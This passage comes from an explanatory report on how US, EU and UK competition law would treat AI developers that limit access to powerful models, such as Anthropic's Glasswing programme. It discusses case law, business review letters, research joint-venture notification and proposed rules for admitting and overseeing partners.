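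Glasswing partners could try this argument for common rules on background checks or the handling of exploits. Such rules might keep some small firms out, but they have a clear purpose and a testable limit. A requirement that an applicant employ 200 people would be much harder to justify as proportionate. Companies with only a commercial relationship may not be able to use the doctrine at all, because the bar and the sports bodies had a role in regulating their members.

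In December 2023, the Court of Justice limited the public-interest argument from *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* in three judgments on sports bodies, including *European Superleague*. Companies can no longer use that argument to defend a restriction by object, and can defend one only under the four conditions of Article 101(3). A month later, the Court applied this rule to minimum fees for Bulgarian lawyers. Developers that agreed to delay their models would therefore have to prove the agreement's benefits with evidence, and couldn't simply argue that the public interest took it outside Article 101.

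*European Superleague* also bears on Anthropic's power to refuse. FIFA and UEFA organise football competitions and also had the power to approve rival ones. The Court held that this power breaks both Article 101 and Article 102 unless it is subject to transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria. Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest when it decides whether the Dutch firm may sell a scanner built on Claude. However, Anthropic controls only its own model, while the football bodies could punish clubs and players who joined a competitor. If the comparison holds, the criteria published in October would help Anthropic a great deal, and the unexplained choices in April would weaken its position. American law, by contrast, didn't require the office-supply cooperative in *Northwest* to give any reasons.

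Under Article 102, a dominant company can also defend a refusal as objectively justified, but courts have been wary of letting companies act as safety regulators. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, made it hard for customers to use other companies' nails and argued that those nails were dangerous. In 1991 an EU court ruled that Britain had laws on dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and that it was not Hilti's place to remove competitors' products from the market on its own initiative.

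Anthropic's position is stronger than Hilti's because the danger comes from Anthropic's own product. *Android Auto* also helps Anthropic, because the Court accepted that a company may refuse access that would compromise the security of its platform. Google's problem was partly timing, as it first said the system supported only media and messaging apps and raised security later (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025). Anthropic has cited security from the start. It would still have to explain why the risk justified refusing a particular firm, which would be easy if the firm had lax account controls and difficult if Anthropic had given access to a near-identical competitor.

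### The British position

Britain's Competition Act 1998 was modelled on the EU rules. Its Chapter I prohibition corresponds to Article 101, with the same four conditions for an exemption, and its Chapter II prohibition corresponds to Article 102. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Since January 2025, Chapter I has applied to agreements that companies carry out abroad if they are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade in the United Kingdom.

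Brexit matters most for refusals to supply. Under section 60A of the Act, British courts and the CMA must generally stay consistent with EU judgments from before 2021, including *Bronner*, *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*, though they may depart from them for listed reasons, such as changes in markets. *Android Auto* and the 2023 sports judgments came later, so a British judge may consider them but needn't follow them. A London testing firm refused access by Anthropic would therefore start with the *Bronner* test, which is harder to meet, and have to persuade the court to relax it. Partners defending a common security rule might also find a British court more open than an EU court to the older public-interest argument.

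The two systems still treat dealings between competitors similarly. When the CMA consulted on its guidance, ICLA UK, a group of in-house competition lawyers, welcomed the CMA's decision to follow the Commission's draft closely. Sheppard Mullin's *New EC Draft HBERs And UK Draft Horizontal Guidelines Shape Horizontal Agreements* reports signs of divergence mainly in joint purchasing and sustainability agreements. The CMA's final guidance, from August 2023, treats secret launch dates and open standards much as the Commission does. Britain also has its own research exemption, with the same 25% limit for competitors.

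A British minister could exclude a joint restriction from Chapter I for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, as ministers have done for agreements in parts of the defence industry. Whether security justified the restriction would be a political decision, set out in a published order, and the partners would not have to prove it in court.

British claimants, like those in the EU, can recover only what they lost, not triple damages as in the United States. But they can join very large class actions. Hua and Belfield cited one against Mastercard that sought £14 billion for 46 million consumers. It later settled for £200 million.

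### What the authorities have said

The European Commission doesn't appear to have commented, as a competition authority, on restricted AI models. The CMA's guidance on competitors predates them. The closest official text is a 2024 joint statement by the Commission, the CMA and the two American agencies, which Pinsent Masons' *International AI competition statement signals joint commitment by antitrust enforcers* describes as a commitment to address competition problems in AI. The authorities warned that they would look closely at claims that interoperability must be sacrificed for privacy or security. The warning concerned products that work together, but a developer that refuses access for security reasons should expect the same scrutiny.

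In June the Commission said US export controls on Anthropic shouldn't be discriminatory, according to a Euronews headline (*US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The Commission was complaining about a government's order, not making a finding about Anthropic's own choice of customers.

Teresa Ribera, the European competition commissioner, spoke about AI in New York on 17 September, five days after Amodei and Altman's public exchange about slowing down. Law360's headline summarised her message as competition mitigating the risk of AI, which suggests little sympathy for developers that want to compete less. In the extract published by the European Commission, Ribera said that a key aim was to stop large technology companies from "leveraging their dominance of the past into AI". On that view, Google and Microsoft would attract more suspicion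 than Anthropic, particularly if they used early access to Mythos to strengthen products that already lead their markets.

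## Rules and legal clearances that reduce the antitrust risk

Much of the antitrust risk in an access programme depends on things the developer controls, such as who decides on admission and what partners may discuss. The developer can settle these in its rules before anyone sues. It can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether the department would object to the programme, though the answer wouldn't bind a court or prevent an excluded competitor from suing.

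### Eight rules and their costs

The rules below follow from the American cases, and most would help in Europe and Britain too. No authority has endorsed them as a set.

| Rule | What it helps prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published admission criteria | Refusals meant to please a partner | Impostors can tailor their applications |
| A decision-maker independent of partners | A boycott carried out through the developer | The developer loses some of what partners know about applicants |
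| Written reasons and an appeal | Anticompetitive refusals that nobody notices | Delay, and clues to how the developer spots bad actors |
| Defensive use only, with audits | Use of the model to improve unrelated products | Auditors see private code |
| Separate staff | Competitors' secrets reaching sales and product teams | Small firms may have too few people |
| Security-only agenda | Talk about prices or launches | Lawyers at meetings, and less candid discussion |
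| Publication of lessons | Useful methods staying inside the group | Attackers can read them too |
| An end date | A head start becoming permanent | Access may widen before repairs are finished |

Admission criteria are easiest to defend when they measure the risk of admitting a firm, not the firm's size. A developer can fairly ask whether an applicant protects its accounts and has handled earlier flaws responsibly. Favouring applicants whose software 100 million people depend on makes sense in the first weeks, when the developer can supervise only a few partners, but less so a year later. Partners shouldn't help write the criteria, because they could write them to favour themselves.

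The court order in *Associated Press* is a good model for keeping partners out of admission decisions. CrowdStrike could still tell Anthropic in writing that a firm had leaked a client's data, and Anthropic could check the claim. But CrowdStrike would have no vote, and Anthropic wouldn't tell it who had applied.

That doesn't help a scanner company that competes with the developer itself, but an outside monitor could hear its appeal. The Federal Trade Commission used a monitor in May when it let 365 Retail Markets, a maker of self-service shopping kiosks, buy a company whose payment software competing kiosks needed. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), 365 must connect its software and hardware with other companies' products on fair and non-discriminatory terms for ten years. However, the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that such promises are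 often difficult or impossible to enforce.

Common rules also remain subject to section 1 when an outside body is in charge of them. Diversity Lab, which closed in June, certified law firms that considered a diverse pool of candidates. The commission investigated it partly to find out whether the firms' agreements were collusive. An independent body that admits users to restricted models should expect similar questions if competing partners have agreed to follow its decisions.

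Checking that partners use a model only for defense is harder than monitoring for attacks. A misuse filter would not flag a request to make a spreadsheet program faster, even though the request would break the defensive-use rule. An independent auditor could sample a partner's records and report only violations, so Google would not have to show Anthropic more of its code. Even an auditor would struggle to classify a scan of unreleased software, because the scan makes the product safer but may also speed up its launch.

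Antitrust regulators have long required some companies to keep certain staff separate. When Northrop Grumman bought a maker of rocket motors in 2018, the Federal Trade Commission made it wall off that business because competing missile makers needed the motors too. In April the commission sought public comment on Northrop's request to lift the order. A five-person security vendor can't separate its staff this way because the same people fix flaws, plan the product and sell it. The developer may therefore have to send that vendor less information about other partners' flaws.

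Even when partners discuss only security, there need to be limits on what they may agree to. In April, a week after Glasswing began, the advertising companies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled with the Federal Trade Commission. Arnold & Porter report that the companies have to stop using common "brand safety" standards, which are rules about where advertisements may appear. Competitors evidently can't protect an agreement about whom to do business with by calling it a safety standard. Glasswing partners can discuss how to repair a flaw, but each should decide alone whether to stop buying from a company that was slow to repair one.

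A fixed end date for restricted access is easy for outsiders to check, but software makers may not have issued their patches by then. The developer could set a date and allow itself to extend it if it publishes its reasons. It should set and extend the date without the partners' agreement, because competitors who agreed on the date would be deciding together how long to keep others out.

### One programme with four changes

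A hypothetical developer gives a restricted model to two browser makers, which together serve 80% of users, and to three security vendors with a small share of a crowded market. It refuses a third browser maker and a fourth vendor. The developer chose the partners on its own, using unpublished criteria. Each partner has promised to protect the model and use it for defence, and the programme has no end date.

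The two firms that were refused access have a weak case under US law. Because the refusals were unilateral, section 2 of the Sherman Act applies, and the firms would have to prove that the developer had monopoly power or was dangerously close to getting it. They could also challenge the five contracts under section 1, but a court would treat those as vertical agreements, apply the rule of reason and probably accept the limit to defensive use.

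**A partner veto.** The antitrust case becomes much stronger if every contract lets a partner veto applicants that compete with it. A veto held by only one browser maker would still be part of a vertical agreement, but if both held one, a court might infer a common plan to control who can compete with them. It wouldn't do so automatically, because each would want a veto whether or not the other had one, but a message in which they discussed the third browser maker would probably be enough. The third browser maker could then ask for per se treatment, because its two competitors have 80% of the market. The fourth vendor would have a harder case, because the three vendors lack market power. It would have to show that the model was essential to its business, which is difficult if another developer sells something similar.

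**Open criteria.** If the developer has no veto clause, publishing its access criteria changes the evidence in a dispute but not the legal test, because American law never required it to explain a unilateral refusal. A vendor that clearly fails a requirement for secure accounts would struggle to argue that the developer refused it to protect a partner. But a vendor that is refused despite meeting every requirement can cite the criteria as evidence of pretext. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer vague criteria, though these would also make honest refusals harder to defend.

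**Shared launch dates.** Suppose the developer asks both browser makers when their new versions will ship, so that it can reserve computing power for a final scan, and puts the dates on a calendar that both can see. The browser makers are then exchanging current, specific and secret plans through a common supplier, in a market they dominate. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, but the defence would be weak because the developer could have scheduled the scans without showing either company the other's date.

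If the browser makers used the calendar to agree on a delay, the agreement would restrain output and could be criminal. In May the Justice Department indicted four makers of shipping containers for allegedly agreeing to limit factory hours, installing cameras to check that everyone complied and setting up a fund to penalise cheats. The excluded browser maker might benefit from its competitors' delay, so the Justice Department or business customers would be more likely to sue than it would.

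**A six-month limit.** Here the original terms apply, but the developer announces that it will open the programme to every qualified firm after six months. This helps it most under section 2 and the rule of reason, because courts give little weight to such brief market power. It also helps the developer answer the argument that it could have used a less restrictive rule. But the limit doesn't excuse a boycott, and a partner veto would still be horizontal even if it lasted only six months. A vendor that lost a three-year contract in the second month could also still claim its losses.

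### Business review letters

A developer that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department's Antitrust Division issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?*, but the programme was then inactive for five years. It was still inactive in April 2026, when Singh recommended such a letter for Glasswing. On 8 July 2026 Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general, announced its return and gave companies an "open invitation" to seek guidance.

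Under the Department of Justice's *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, companies write to the head of the division and disclose everything relevant, including complete contracts and any oral understandings. The division can ask for more information and make its own inquiries. It may then state its enforcement intentions, decline to answer or take some other position. Companies can rely only on a signed letter from the division.

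The Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* lists optional material that can speed up the department's answer to a request about an information exchange. The list covers a sample of the information, the method of sharing it, the safeguards, and the identity and importance of competitors that won't take part. If Glasswing partners submitted all of this, they would have to tell the department which browser makers and security vendors they were leaving out, and those are the firms most likely to object.

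The department aims to answer such requests within 60 to 90 days, but this is not a deadline. Morrison Foerster says the usual wait is three to six months and expects staff shortages to lengthen it. Downloadable models are about half a year behind closed ones, so a developer that applies when it finishes a model might lose most of its lead before it gets an answer. It would be better to submit standing rules for admission and information sharing before the next restricted model is ready.

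A favourable letter gives limited protection. It describes the division's intention on the day it was written. The division can still sue later, although it says it has never brought criminal charges over fully disclosed conduct that it had said it wouldn't challenge. The letter covers only the companies that joined the request, so a letter to Anthropic alone wouldn't cover Google or CrowdStrike. It also doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who are suing over the alleged AI slowdown.

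Applying also has risks. The division may keep the documents and use them for any governmental purpose, even if the companies withdraw the request. It publishes the request and its answer together, and normally publishes the supporting material within 30 days. Companies can ask it to withhold material if they show good cause. That should be easy for details of an unpatched flaw, but perhaps not for embarrassing admission records.

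The biggest obstacle for Glasswing is that the division considers only proposed conduct. According to a copy of the department's introduction to the procedure, posted by Patently-O (2013), refusals usually concern conduct already under way. Partners had been sharing information for months by the time the letters returned. Anthropic could still ask about a change, such as a new pool of flaw reports or a common rule for the next model, but it probably could not get approval for what partners have already done.

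No request from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google about an access programme appears to be public, but one could be pending, because the division publishes requests only when it acts on them. In 2023, Anthropic asked regulators for general guidance on safety coordination between companies.

### The COVID-19 letters

Singh points to 2020 as proof that the department can move faster. In March of that year, the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to resolve requests about public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The department issued nine letters in 2020, after a decade in which it received fewer than five requests a year.

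On 4 April 2020 the US Department of Justice told McKesson and four other medical distributors that it didn't intend to challenge their work with federal agencies to find and deliver protective equipment and medicines. The distributors had said they wouldn't use the collaboration to raise prices or reduce output. In July the department cleared six drug companies to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments, so that production could expand before anyone knew which treatments would work. The drug companies had agreed not to exchange prices or production costs.

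These letters are useful precedents for sharing flaw reports, where the companies could also promise to leave out commercial information. They are much weaker precedents for a joint delay, because the drug companies wanted to produce more, whereas developers that agreed to hold back their models would be supplying less. Federal agencies also took part in the distributors' work, so the department could know what the companies were doing.

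### Singh's conditions compared with Hanley and Rao's safety talks

Singh wants the review process to limit what partners exchange, how long they have exclusive access and what they use the model for. Officials would check how partners keep the model away from their commercial products, whether the security reasons are real and whether the restriction harms competition more than necessary. They would also try to stop the group's best practices from becoming standards that keep others out.

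These conditions match three of the rules in the table: defensive use, a security-only agenda and an end date. Singh complains that Anthropic's selection was unclear, but her conditions don't include published criteria or an appeal, so they would do little for a firm that Anthropic had refused. She also says the process could "stipulate" limits, which makes a letter sound more like a court order than it is. The companies would promise the limits in their request and lose the letter's protection if they broke them.

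Hanley and Rao want to structure talks among AI developers about safety and the pace of development, while Singh is concerned with customers who share one developer's model. Both proposals would put limits on cooperation instead of exempting it from antitrust law. But Singh trusts the Justice Department to supervise, while Hanley and Rao offer their structure as a stopgap until Washington has "real leadership". Talks about pace need tighter rules than talks about software flaws, even if the agenda is limited to safety, because competitors would be discussing how soon they will release their products.

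### Notifying a research joint venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can give firmer protection to companies that do research together. It covers joint research, development and testing, some joint production, and the work of standards bodies. Courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason, even if the companies have not disclosed it.

Companies can limit the damages they might owe by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of their identities and the venture's purpose within 90 days of signing their agreement. The government then publishes a notice in the Federal Register. A plaintiff who later wins can recover its actual losses, with interest and legal costs, but not three times those losses.

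Notification doesn't depend on an official's approval, as a business review letter does, and it limits what private plaintiffs can win. But the companies can still lose, and the government can still sue to stop them. The protection covers only the notified project. It doesn't cover exchanges of prices, costs or marketing plans that the research doesn't reasonably require, or agreements that restrict how members market their other products.

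Google, Microsoft and Cisco could probably notify a project under the Act to build and test a common system for finding flaws. The Act wouldn't cover an agreement to launch their browsers or routers on the same day. The Act and the European research exemption probably wouldn't cover Glasswing as a whole, because the partners' separate searches aren't joint research. Sharing what they learn is closer to joint research, especially if they write down a research plan and limit the exchange to it.

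The Act limits the damages a standards body may have to pay, but it doesn't give the same protection to a company that helps write a standard and stands to profit from it. If Google engineers helped a standards body adopt a scanning rule that small browser makers couldn't meet, Google might still owe triple damages.

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government can let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long allowed states to replace competition with regulation, but the state must clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise the companies. A governor's letter of encouragement wouldn't be enough. California, for example, would need officials who could review an agreement on restricted models and reject parts of it. The state's approval would have no effect on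 European law.

### The withdrawn guidelines and their replacement

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published in 2000. The guidelines distinguished agreements that are illegal per se from those that require closer analysis. For the second group, they explained how the agencies weighed a collaboration's purpose, the participants' market power and the benefits that the agreement was reasonably necessary to achieve.

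They also contained two "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would ordinarily leave alone. The first covered collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20% of each affected market. The second covered joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se. A few small security vendors that pooled their methods might have qualified for the first zone. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together would have had far too large a share of cloud computing for that zone, but they might have had a better chance under the second because several other companies can build tools that find flaws.

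The agencies withdrew the guidelines partly because they didn't address new technologies such as AI, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented because the agencies offered no replacement. The agencies said their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information remained in place, so companies that exchange reports of security flaws still have some official reassurance.

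On 23 February 2026, the agencies, under new leadership, opened an inquiry into possible new guidance. Ferguson said their predecessors had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment". The Federal Trade Commission asked which topics and technologies the guidance should cover, with suggestions including joint licensing, data sharing and "conditional dealing with competitors". The last could describe a developer that supplies a competing scanner company on special terms. Comments were due by 24 April, 17 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing.

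Abbott asked the agencies to protect four kinds of AI collaboration:

- research and testing before a product goes on sale;
- building data centres and the power supplies they need;
- technical standards, safety testing and ways to make products work together;
- sharing information about privacy, security and moving data between services.

He would require firewalls around sensitive information that a research project doesn't need. He also suggests safeguards for information sharing, such as aggregated data, restricted access and an independent administrator. His plan would help Glasswing partners that shared technical methods, but not a group that used its access rules to keep competitors out.

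The Competitive Enterprise Institute focused on AI safety and cybersecurity and, unlike Abbott, discussed Glasswing, including Singh's warning. It wants a safe harbour for both subjects and an update to the 2014 statement, because AI developers also need to share information about jailbreaks and attempts to corrupt a model's training data. That seems reasonable, because such information reveals little about prices.

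The institute's wider proposal is more doubtful. It would extend the safe harbour to "model drift" (unwanted changes in a model's behaviour) and hallucinations, where a model makes things up. Developers compete to reduce these faults, and sharing the failure rates of unreleased models could weaken that competition. Andreessen Horowitz's proposal to deny safe harbours to companies with market power in concentrated industries would reduce that risk, though it might exclude the developers with the most useful safety information.

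The agencies don't appear to have issued new guidance by early December. They were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, several antitrust experts consulted by the Chamber were still asking for guidance. One suggested promptly issued business review letters, or the Federal Trade Commission's equivalent, advisory opinions, to reassure companies and set limits. Another thought a review letter would suit the problem well but wished for more confidence in the current agencies.

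Ferguson may not be quick to reassure the largest developers. In September he doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His remark concerned joint limits on development, so it doesn't rule out a safe harbour for flaw reports. Until the agencies publish new guidance, lawyers can still use the 2000 guidelines to predict how officials will reason, but their clients can't rely on either safety zone.
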